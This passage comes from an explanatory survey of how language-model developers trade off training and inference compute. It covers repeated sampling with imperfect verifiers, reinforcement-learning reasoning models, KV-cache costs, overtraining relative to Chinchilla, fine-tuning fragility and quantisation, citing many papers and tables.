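The larger model in the first example got 30% with one attempt and no verifier. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers, the small model can never match that.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in practice. They generated at least 50 programs per task on two sets of simple programming tasks. They used each set's original unit tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For several models, accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would let them match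 it. One accepted program was meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers.

The best limit on attempts was often low, even when compute was assumed to be free. The model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. When a wrong program was assumed to do four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested. The problem came mostly from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit.

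Having several AI judges vote on each answer doesn't always help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Adding judges lowered the share of accepted answers that were correct on MATH, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Every fixed rule Iyengar tested for dividing compute between attempts and checking fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best choice in some setting, while a plan based on a small trial with known answers stayed within 0.8 points.

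### Tests on newer models

Small models still gain a lot from repeated attempts at longer tasks. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, had models configure systems, repair code and process data by typing commands into a terminal. They compared the small model Qwen3.5-9B with GLM-5.2, a much stronger open model, on two sets of tasks. In the rows with 32 attempts, Qwen3.5-9B made all of them.

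| | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, one attempt | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| 32 attempts, Qwen3.5-9B chooses | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 chooses | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| 32 attempts, perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5.2, one attempt | 72.8% | 62.3% |

On the easier set, the small model found more solutions in 32 attempts than GLM-5.2 did in one, but neither model, acting as judge, could identify them reliably enough for the small model to stay ahead. On the harder set, the small model would have scored lower than GLM-5.2 even if the judge had always picked the best attempt. The judges only read records of the attempts, and they might have done better if they could have run their own tests.

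Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks, solved 55.1% of TBLite in one attempt. Within 32 attempts it solved 84.0%, about the same as the original model. On TBLite, the extra training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. On the harder set, it also raised the share solved within 32 attempts, from 56.2% to 61.8%.

Letting the small model try first and pass on only the tasks it predicts it will fail could save compute, but this depends on accurate predictions. Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own success rate on TBLite by 38 percentage points, compared with 13 for GLM-5.2, so its estimates are a poor guide to which tasks it should pass on.

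Gains can also be small when most attempts already produce something usable. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured coding agents by the quality of the prediction models they built, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.008, and keeping the best of ten by 0.014. The worst results improved about three times as much as the best, so the main benefit was avoiding a bad run.

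Choosing among attempts is much easier when each problem comes with a way to check them. Each visual puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 includes a few solved examples, and a program that fails on them must be wrong. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) used DeepSeek V3.2 with its long-reasoning mode switched off. With a single direct answer per puzzle, the model solved 15.5% of 400 public puzzles. They then had several copies of the model look for patterns, used the copies' notes to write candidate programs, and tested these on the examples. With two final answers allowed per puzzle, this method solved 57.5% of the puzzles at $0.25 each.

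Using the examples to choose among candidates already achieved about 95% of what a perfect choice would have, so further improvement had to come mainly from better candidates. When Moghe and Chin let the system go back and look for new patterns after a program failed, it solved 67.25% of the puzzles at $0.62 each.

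## Longer reasoning and the exchange rate between training and inference compute

A model can spend extra inference compute on one long attempt instead of many short ones. Before answering, it writes out intermediate steps, checks them and backtracks when it finds a mistake. Researchers call this working a *reasoning trace* and models trained to produce it reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known example. Up to a point, long traces let a model match the scores of one trained with more compute. How favorable this trade-off is depends on how one measures the resources a long trace uses.

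### How reinforcement learning produces long answers

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how this turned an ordinary pretrained model into a reasoning model called R1-Zero. For each question in maths, coding or logic, the training system

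1. generates 16 answers,
2. scores each one, mainly on whether the final answer is correct,
3. compares each score with the average for the group: advantage = (score − mean) / standard deviation,
4. adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, their scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. A weak model therefore learns little from hard questions, because it often fails every attempt. A model that solves a question 5% of the time fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time, and one that solves it 0.5% of the time fails them all 92% of the time.

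R1-Zero's reasoning traces grew to thousands of tokens during training because longer reasoning led to more correct answers, even though the score did not reward length directly. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training.

Rewarding length itself does not have the same effect. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes rewarding a 2-billion-parameter model for longer answers to questions about images. The answers became much longer but hardly more accurate.

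### What a better starting model adds

Reinforcement learning initially used little compute compared with pretraining. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. At that scale, developers need to know whether reinforcement learning can make up for a smaller or less thoroughly pretrained model.

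Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this on chess, where training takes little enough compute to repeat many times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and fine-tuned them to write out possible lines of play before moving. They then trained the models on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, giving a reward only if every move was right.

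Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after any given amount of reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score by a roughly constant amount, which was larger for models pretrained on more tokens. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model that the team pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

The best split of compute still shifted towards reinforcement learning as the total budget grew, because pretraining has diminishing returns too. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

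This training mostly raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. For the larger models, the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly. A user could therefore get part of the benefit of reinforcement learning from repeated attempts and a good verifier instead.

Larger models also learn more from each unit of compute in this stage, but *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that this advantage levelled off in maths training. At equal training compute, a 32-billion-parameter model at first outperformed a 72-billion-parameter one, because each training step used less compute and it could take more of them.

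### Token budgets

After training, a *token budget* controls how long a model reasons. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to enforce one. The software can cut off the reasoning trace at a limit, block the token that ends the trace, or insert text that prompts the model to continue. Some models have settings such as low, medium and high effort.

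Comparing models at equal token counts favours the larger model. By the 2N rule, generating 8,000 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as generating 64,000 with a 4-billion-parameter model.

For sparse models, compute per token depends on the number of active parameters. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which have 3.6 and 5.1 billion active parameters. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. It uses only about 1.4 times as much compute per token, so the comparison is nearly fair in terms of compute, although the larger model needs far more memory.

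A system can also divide the same token budget in different ways, such as using 32,000 tokens for one trace or for eight traces of 4,000. If the model makes an early mistake in a single trace, it has to notice and correct it. With separate traces, some may avoid the mistake, but the system then has to choose between their answers.

### When longer traces do worse

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared ways of using inference compute on eight open models, testing them on AIME problems and GPQA science questions. The abstract gives a range of 7 to 235 billion parameters, but the smallest model listed has 32 billion, so the results provide little evidence about really small models. The table shows how often five of the models were right on their shorter and longer traces, divided at each model's median length.

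| Model | Easy, short trace | Easy, long trace | Hard, short trace | Hard, long trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (no special reasoning training) | 90% | 52% | 51% | 20% |

On easy problems, short traces were right more often for every model. On hard problems, long traces were much better for Qwen3-32B, slightly better for GPT-OSS-120B and worse for DeepSeek-R1. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the reinforcement learning method explains the difference, since the one used for R1 has a known bias related to answer length. This remains a guess, because there were so few models and they also differ in other ways.

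The table does not show that cutting a long trace short would make it more accurate. Models tend to write more on problems they struggle with, and difficulty still varies within the broad "easy" and "hard" groups. Some long traces may also have hit the token limit, which was only 5,000 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct and 8,000 for GPT-OSS-120B. Stronger evidence for overthinking comes from Gema and colleagues, whose work the paper cites. They found that longer reasoning could reinforce errors and lower accuracy on artificial tasks such as counting with distracting details.

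No method of using the compute was best for every model. A majority vote over eight traces was usually the most accurate. Taking the answer from the first trace to finish did almost as well for QwQ-32B on AIME 2024, with 80.0% against 83.3%, a difference of one problem. For Qwen3-32B, doing this reduced accuracy from 90% to 40%. Beam search never improved with a wider beam and often got worse. The version tested kept the partial answers to which the model assigned the highest probability, without the separate scoring model that Snell and colleagues used.

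The shortcut also saves fewer tokens than the paper's counts suggest. The paper reports about 10,400 tokens per problem for QwQ-32B, compared with 106,000 for the vote, but the first figure seems to leave out the seven unfinished traces. Eight traces running in parallel until the first finishes, after about 9,600 tokens, would generate roughly 77,000 tokens in total.

### Dividing a budget between questions

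A model gets more out of a fixed token budget if it uses the tokens where they help most. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models maths exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. The models saw all the questions and their point values at the start and could answer in any order.

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used fewer tokens on the later ones. The five models that the team ran itself seriously attempted 80% of the questions on the shortest exams and 40% on the longest. Skipping questions can be sensible when tokens are scarce, but the models chose poorly which ones to skip. Across all seven models, the number of tokens used on a question had a correlation of at most 0.11 with its point value, while the correlation with its position reached −0.48 on the longest exams.

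Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort more evenly, but did not direct it towards valuable questions. For now, a developer who wants to allocate compute well probably has to set a budget for each question from outside the model.

### The cost of reading a long trace

The 2N rule leaves out the time the chip spends reading the KV cache, the stored results for earlier tokens. For a trace of many thousands of tokens, this reading can take much longer than the arithmetic. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen et al. (2025) argue that earlier comparisons, including those by Brown et al., Snell et al. and Wu et al., made small models look too good because they ignored this reading time.

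Their formula converts memory traffic into an equivalent number of FLOP. For k attempts of L tokens each, after a prompt of P tokens, it is

cost = 2kNL + kr(2P + L)SL + I(2P + kL)SL

The first term is the usual parameter arithmetic, the second is the arithmetic of attention, and the third is the time spent reading the cache. S is how many numbers the cache holds per token, and r is how many attention calculations share each number. I is how many FLOP the chip could do in the time it takes to read one byte. The formula leaves out the time to read the parameters, which batching makes negligible on a busy server.

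When the prompt is short, the last two terms grow with the square of the trace length. This affects small models more because their caches are not much smaller than those of large models. Qwen3-32B has 53 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but its cache is only 2.3 times as large. For 32,000 tokens, the smaller model needs 3.5 GB of cache, almost three times the size of the model.

The table below uses I = 300, roughly the value for an Nvidia H100. It omits the prompt and the attention arithmetic, which is small compared with the memory traffic.

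| Length of answer | Cost of 32B relative to 0.6B, by the 2N rule | With cache reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 53 times | 5.6 times |
| 10,000 tokens | 53 times | 2.6 times |
| 30,000 tokens | 53 times | 2.4 times |

Sadhukhan and colleagues give another example, comparing models with 14 billion and 4 billion parameters. Based on parameter counts alone, generating 8,000 tokens with the larger model takes about as much compute as generating 24,000 with the smaller one. Once attention and memory traffic dominate, the smaller model can generate only about 9,000 tokens with the same resources, so it loses nearly all the extra thinking time that was supposed to make up for its size.

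On AIME 2024, the team found a threshold at about 14 billion parameters for the Qwen3 models. Below it, moving to a larger model raised accuracy more than using the same resources for longer traces or more attempts. Only the 14B and 32B models were worth running for more than 10,000 tokens. Choosing models this way reduced the resources needed to reach a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. The threshold was 7 billion for a set of Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. It depends on how the models were trained and on how fast the cache grows with model size. Doubling the parameters makes the cache 1.18 times as large in the Qwen3 family, but 1.55 times as large in OPT, an older family from Meta.

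The result also assumes a data centre with many simultaneous users. On a laptop serving one person, reading the parameters can take most of the time, which favours small models again. *Sparse attention* also helps small models. The model reads only the parts of the cache that seem most relevant to the next token, so the resources needed no longer grow with the square of the length. In the team's tests, this made models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters competitive over a much wider range of budgets.

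### Measured exchange rates

The exchange rate is how much more inference compute a model needs to perform as well as one trained with ten times as much compute. Jones (2021) measured it in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* for Hex, where two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained neural networks through self-play with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method that searches possible continuations before each move. A larger search takes more inference compute.

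On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much search, and ten times as much search replaced about seven times as much training. Jones had expected that much less search would be needed to replace a given amount of training. He argues that the two replace each other so easily because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

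In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI estimated this trade-off between training and inference compute for several techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates as orders of magnitude, converted here into multiples. Each row gives the most a developer can save on one kind of compute and how much more of the other kind this requires.

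| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model for longer | 16 times | 5 times |
| Tree search in games | 40 times | 40 times |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Repeated attempts, answers cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| Repeated attempts, answers expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times |

Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb was that a developer could cut training compute tenfold by increasing inference compute somewhat more than tenfold. The rows for repeated attempts imply an increase of 28 to 100 times. They gave no figure for written reasoning, and models trained for it did not yet exist. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on their work and Jones's, and estimates that ten times more inference compute is worth three to ten times more pretraining.

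Ruiloba Portilla's analysis, from a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers reasoning models. It groups published test results by training compute and finds how many tokens the best models in each group needed to score 70% on GPQA. Those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The first figure is 14.4 times the second, or 1.16 orders of magnitude more, but the article reports 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.

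The corrected factor is close to Jones's 15, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the GPQA figure measures tokens, not compute. If both groups had followed the Chinchilla rule, the models with ten times the training compute would have had about 3.2 times as many parameters. By the 2N rule, the smaller models would then need only about 4.5 times as much compute as the larger ones to generate 14.4 times as many tokens. Counting memory traffic would raise that figure. The two groups also contain different models from different developers, so better training methods may account for some of the gap. For many closed models, the training compute is an estimate.

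### Why the rates hold only over a limited range

In Hex, a network's playing strength follows an S-shaped curve as its search grows, rising steeply in the middle and then leveling off. More search therefore can't bring a poorly trained network to every level of play. In the other direction, more training can replace search only until the search has shrunk to a single position.

Language models have similar limits. A model that already answers without a reasoning trace has no reasoning tokens left to cut. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens for models from every period examined, though newer models usually levelled off later. If the GPQA exchange rate held across a thousandfold gap in training compute, the weaker model would need about 3,000 times as many tokens, far beyond the range of the data.

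Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* estimates that the range over which training and inference compute can usefully be traded often spans a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside it. The range is widest for problems whose answers are easy to check reliably.

Within that range, the exchange rate determines how a developer should divide compute between training a model and running it. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and that ten times more training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of ten. The lab can then get the same performance with 10 units of each, or 20 in total instead of 101. In general, if increasing training compute by b orders of magnitude reduces the inference compute needed by a orders of magnitude, total compute is lowest when training makes up a/(a + b) of it. Training's share is 54% at Jones's rate, and 67%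 if ten times more training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of 100. Even a large error in the exchange rate therefore changes the best split only moderately, as long as the developer can predict how much people will use the model.

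## Choosing model size for the use a model will get

The Chinchilla rule doesn't account for the compute needed to run a model, so developers often train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, which is called overtraining. This takes more compute during training but less for each answer afterward. How far to overtrain depends mainly on how many tokens the model will process for its users.

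### Adding served tokens to the bill

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its whole life:

total compute = 6ND + 2NS

Here S is the number of tokens the model processes for users, including their prompts.

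For example, by the corrected loss formula, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens give a size penalty of 0.0815 and a data penalty of 0.0752, for a total of 0.1567. A 35-billion-parameter model has a size penalty of 0.1037, so to match Chinchilla it must reduce its data penalty to 0.0530, which takes about 3.65 trillion training tokens. Training it takes 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, 30% more than Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³. But it uses 70 billion fewer FLOP for every token it serves, so the savings offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion served tokens. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) calls such a point a deployment crossover.

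The best size for a given amount of use follows from comparing two small changes. Removing 1% of the parameters saves 1% of the total bill and raises the loss by 0.01 × αA/N^α. Adding 1% more training tokens costs 1% of the training bill and lowers the loss by 0.01 × βB/D^β. At the best size, both changes trade loss for compute at the same rate, which gives

αA/N^α = (1 + S/3D) × βB/D^β

When S, the number of served tokens, is zero, this is the Chinchilla condition. As S grows, the developer should accept a larger size penalty. The table lists models that all match Chinchilla's loss and the amount of use for which each is the best choice.

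| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | Best for this many served tokens | Inference compute relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.1 trillion | 0.03 |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 6.2 × 10²³ | 2 trillion | 0.3 |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 9 trillion | 0.9 |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 310 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 41 trillion | 1.8 |
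| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 810 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 trillion | 2.9 |
| 15 billion | 76 trillion | 5,100 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 1,500 trillion | 6.6 |

At 10 trillion served tokens, the 35-billion-parameter model uses 26% less total compute than Chinchilla. Sardana and colleagues report a similar saving of 28% for the same number of served tokens. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model, they recommend training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. They used the original Chinchilla coefficients, so their exact sizes would change with the corrected fit.

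Savings in money can be much larger than savings in FLOPs. A chip that generates text one token at a time for a few users may do only about 1% of the arithmetic it is capable of, while training typically reaches 40% to 60%. Sardana and colleagues assumed 1% for generating answers and 50% for training and for reading prompts, with 70 prompt tokens and 215 answer tokens per request. If chips cost the same for training and inference, an average served token then costs about 38 times as much per FLOP as training does, and the 35-billion-parameter model in the example pays off after about 67 billion served tokens instead of 2.5 trillion. A busy service that batches its requests uses much more of its chips' capacity, so its crossover lies between those figures.

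The developer has to choose the size before knowing how much the model will be used. Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, call the method impractical for this reason. Moderately overestimating use wastes fairly little compute. A developer who builds the 35-billion-parameter model but serves only 1 trillion tokens uses 15% more compute than with Chinchilla. The compute wasted by an underestimate keeps growing with use, but the developer can train a smaller replacement once the demand is clear.

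### Why the two bills tend to be similar

In the table, use rises about 70-fold from the 50-billion row to the 20-billion row, but the ratio of inference to training compute rises less than tenfold. The ratio rises more slowly because heavier use justifies more training, so training compute increases too.

Epoch AI makes the same argument for all the ways of trading training compute against inference compute, and found the pattern in OpenAI's figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Large models at the time trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. OpenAI's training and inference therefore probably used the same order of magnitude of compute each year.

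Epoch AI calculates that training and inference compute should differ by more than a factor of ten only if each tenfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute by less than a tenth of an order of magnitude, or by more than ten orders. None of the measured rates comes close to either extreme. The argument fails if developers have already used up the known ways to save on inference. The last row of the table shows this starting to happen, since even a lot of extra training no longer makes the model much smaller, and inference takes up most of the total compute. Epoch AI's calculation also leaves out that compute bought later is usually cheaper, which favours inference.

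### How small the model can get

According to the corrected formula, a 7-billion-parameter model can't match Chinchilla's loss however much text it is trained on, because its size penalty alone (0.182) is larger than Chinchilla's two penalties together. With unlimited text, the smallest model that could match Chinchilla has about 11 billion parameters, or 15% of the compute-optimal size for that loss. This percentage is the same at every scale but depends on the fit. It is about 10% with the original paper's coefficients and about 20% with those of Czech and colleagues.

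Training requires a very large amount of compute well before that limit. De Vries (2023) calculated in *Go smol or go home* how much extra compute a smaller model needs to reach the same loss, and the blog Educating Silicon repeated the calculation with the corrected coefficients.

| Size relative to compute-optimal | Extra training compute, de Vries | Extra training compute, corrected | Training tokens, corrected |
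|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3% | 3% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 20% | 26% | 2.5 times |
| 40% | 42% | 59% | 4 times |
| 30% | 100% | 166% | 9 times |
| 25% | 188% | 362% | 19 times |

By the corrected figures, a model at 20% of the compute-optimal size needs 15 times the compute and 77 times the tokens. De Vries put what he called the critical model size at about 30% of the compute-optimal size, and described it as a region where returns diminish rather than a hard threshold.

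Sardana and colleagues looked for such a limit by training 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss and average test scores improved throughout that range, although only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. They reported no evidence of a critical size, by which they meant one below which no amount of text is enough.

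But a model's loss can keep falling without ever reaching the target. For a model with 150 million parameters, the corrected formula predicts that going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by another 0.10, while the size penalty stays at 0.69. The absence of a plateau in the experiment shows that small models keep learning for a very long time. Showing that they can match much larger models would require comparing them at the same loss.

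The same runs also suggest that the formula overestimates how much long training lowers the loss. Sardana and colleagues fitted it first to their runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter and then to all of them. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the first fit predicts that increasing the training data from 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.25, and the second predicts about 0.14. Neither fit described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. Most of the Chinchilla runs also had ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters, so the small models in the tables above probably need more text than the formula predicts.

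### Choosing size, training and number of attempts together

Sardana and colleagues assume one answer per question. If the system will make many attempts at each question, a smaller model has another advantage, because more attempts fit into the same inference budget. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) choose the model size N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k together. They separately limit training compute, 6ND, and inference compute, 2Nk per token of the answer.

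They tried two formulas. One predicts the average of −ln(pass@k) over all questions by adding a term to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

If the model uses its whole inference budget C, it can make k = C/(2N) attempts, and the new term becomes G × (2N/C)^γ. This term grows with model size, so the best model is smaller than the one the Chinchilla rule gives. A weakness of the formula is that extra attempts lower L by the same amount for a good model as for a poor one.

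The other formula predicts accuracy directly. It uses the Chinchilla formula to predict the loss on the task and converts this into an average success rate with a sigmoid. To allow for differences in difficulty, Roberts and colleagues assume that success rates on individual questions follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, a and b. Then

pass@k = 1 − Beta(a, b + k) / Beta(a, b)

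where Beta is a standard mathematical function.

The team had 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. Of these, 85 came from Porian and colleagues, and the team trained the other 21, which were heavily overtrained, itself. When the team fitted the formulas only to the 85, the first predicted the results of the overtrained models with an average error of 2.8%, and the second with 8.4%. Both formulas predicted somewhat better results than the overtrained models achieved.

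Under both formulas, the optimal model was heavily overtrained relative to the Chinchilla rule, and direct comparisons supported this. The next table compares models with the same training compute (2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and the same inference compute per token (2 × 10⁹ FLOP). Each score is pass@k, where k is the number of attempts that fit within the model's inference budget.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
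|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple facts | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.2% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

The overtrained models also performed better on the other three tasks. On LAMBADA, the budgets allow the 37-million-parameter model about 115 billion training tokens (3,100 per parameter) and 27 attempts. The 455-million-parameter model gets 9.4 billion tokens (21 per parameter) and about two attempts.

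The comparison favours the small models because any correct attempt counts. Much of their advantage would probably disappear without a reliable way to pick a correct answer from the 27 guesses. Some scores are also so low that the ranking has little practical meaning.

The recommendations for large models are much less certain than the results in the table. Roberts and colleagues extend their curves to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the compute of their largest runs. They also limit inference compute per answer without adding it up over the model's life, so their recommendations are the same for a rarely used model and a popular one.

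The small models still did better after fine-tuning on three of the tasks. On SciQ, for example, an overtrained model with 84 million parameters scored 66.8%, compared with 57.6% for a Chinchilla-optimal model with 347 million, when the fine-tuning loss covered only the answers. The best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower than before fine-tuning.

### Harder fine-tuning

That last result fits other evidence that long pretraining can make a model harder to adapt. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, copies pretrained on more tokens performed better, up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 2% to 3%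 worse on several tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so a decline might still appear with longer training.

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of very small models, the models that had trained longer lost more of what they had learned. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and at some point the extra damage outweighs the benefit of extra pretraining.

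Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute catastrophic overtraining mainly to the learning-rate decay at the end of pretraining. They examined two models that were trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run. The models' sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

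This is a correlation in very few models, and learning-rate decay can't be the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments, longer training made the models more fragile even though the learning rate fell to zero in every run. But those models had at most 90 million parameters.

If learning rate decay is a large part of the problem, developers can reduce the problem by pretraining without it. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models had higher loss than those trained with decay, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than the best models with decay. The advantage also appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. Developers can also use a lower learning rate during fine-tuning,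 which Rofin and colleagues found preserves more of the model's general abilities.

### More damage from lower precision

Developers often shrink a finished model by *quantisation*, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Rounding the parameters raises the loss. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models and described the increase with this formula, where P is the number of bits after rounding and C, x, y and z are fitted constants:

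extra loss = C × (D^x / N^y) × e^(−P/z)

The exponents x and y are similar, so the damage depends mainly on tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. Since the gains from training shrink as D grows while the rounding damage keeps rising, more training eventually makes the quantised model worse. Most of the models were tiny, and the largest had 1.7 billion parameters, but *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern in public models from the Llama and Qwen families.

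Rounding the parameters during training, so that the model can adapt to it, does not remove the effect. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that the error at 4 bits still grows with the number of training tokens, but at 8 bits quantisation adds almost no error. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), models trained with higher learning rates had smaller quantisation errors.

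This weakens the case for overtraining when memory is the main limit. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up as much memory as a 35-billion-parameter one at 8 bits. A comment on the forum post *Large language models aren't trained enough* therefore argues that developers should look for the best model that fits their limits after compression, which may be a compressed version of a much larger model. Distillation is another way to start from a larger model. The Sardana calculation considers neither compression nor distillation.

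### Running out of text

Sardana and colleagues assume that new training text is always available. In the Chinchilla example, a model with 20 billion parameters needs 16 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, and one with 15 billion needs 76 trillion. Better models need even more text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens. If the developer halved the model's size, the 2.5-fold increase in the corrected table would raise that to more than 50 trillion. Developers can repeat text, but the repeated text may help less.

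When training text is scarce, the advice reverses, because a larger model needs less text to reach the same loss. Educating Silicon calculates that a model twice the compute-optimal size needs 57% of the tokens and 15% more training compute. A model ten times the optimal size needs only 29% of the tokens, but it takes 2.9 times the training compute and ten times the compute per token to run. A developer in a field with little text might accept the extra compute if the model will have few users. With many users, the developer has to weigh the cost of more data, perhaps generated by other models, against the cost of running a bigger model.

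### Designing for speed at a fixed size

Parameter count is only a rough guide to serving cost. Bian and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B generates text faster than Qwen3-0.6B, although it has the same number of layers and more than twice as many parameters. For its size, the larger model needs less attention computation and a smaller KV cache.

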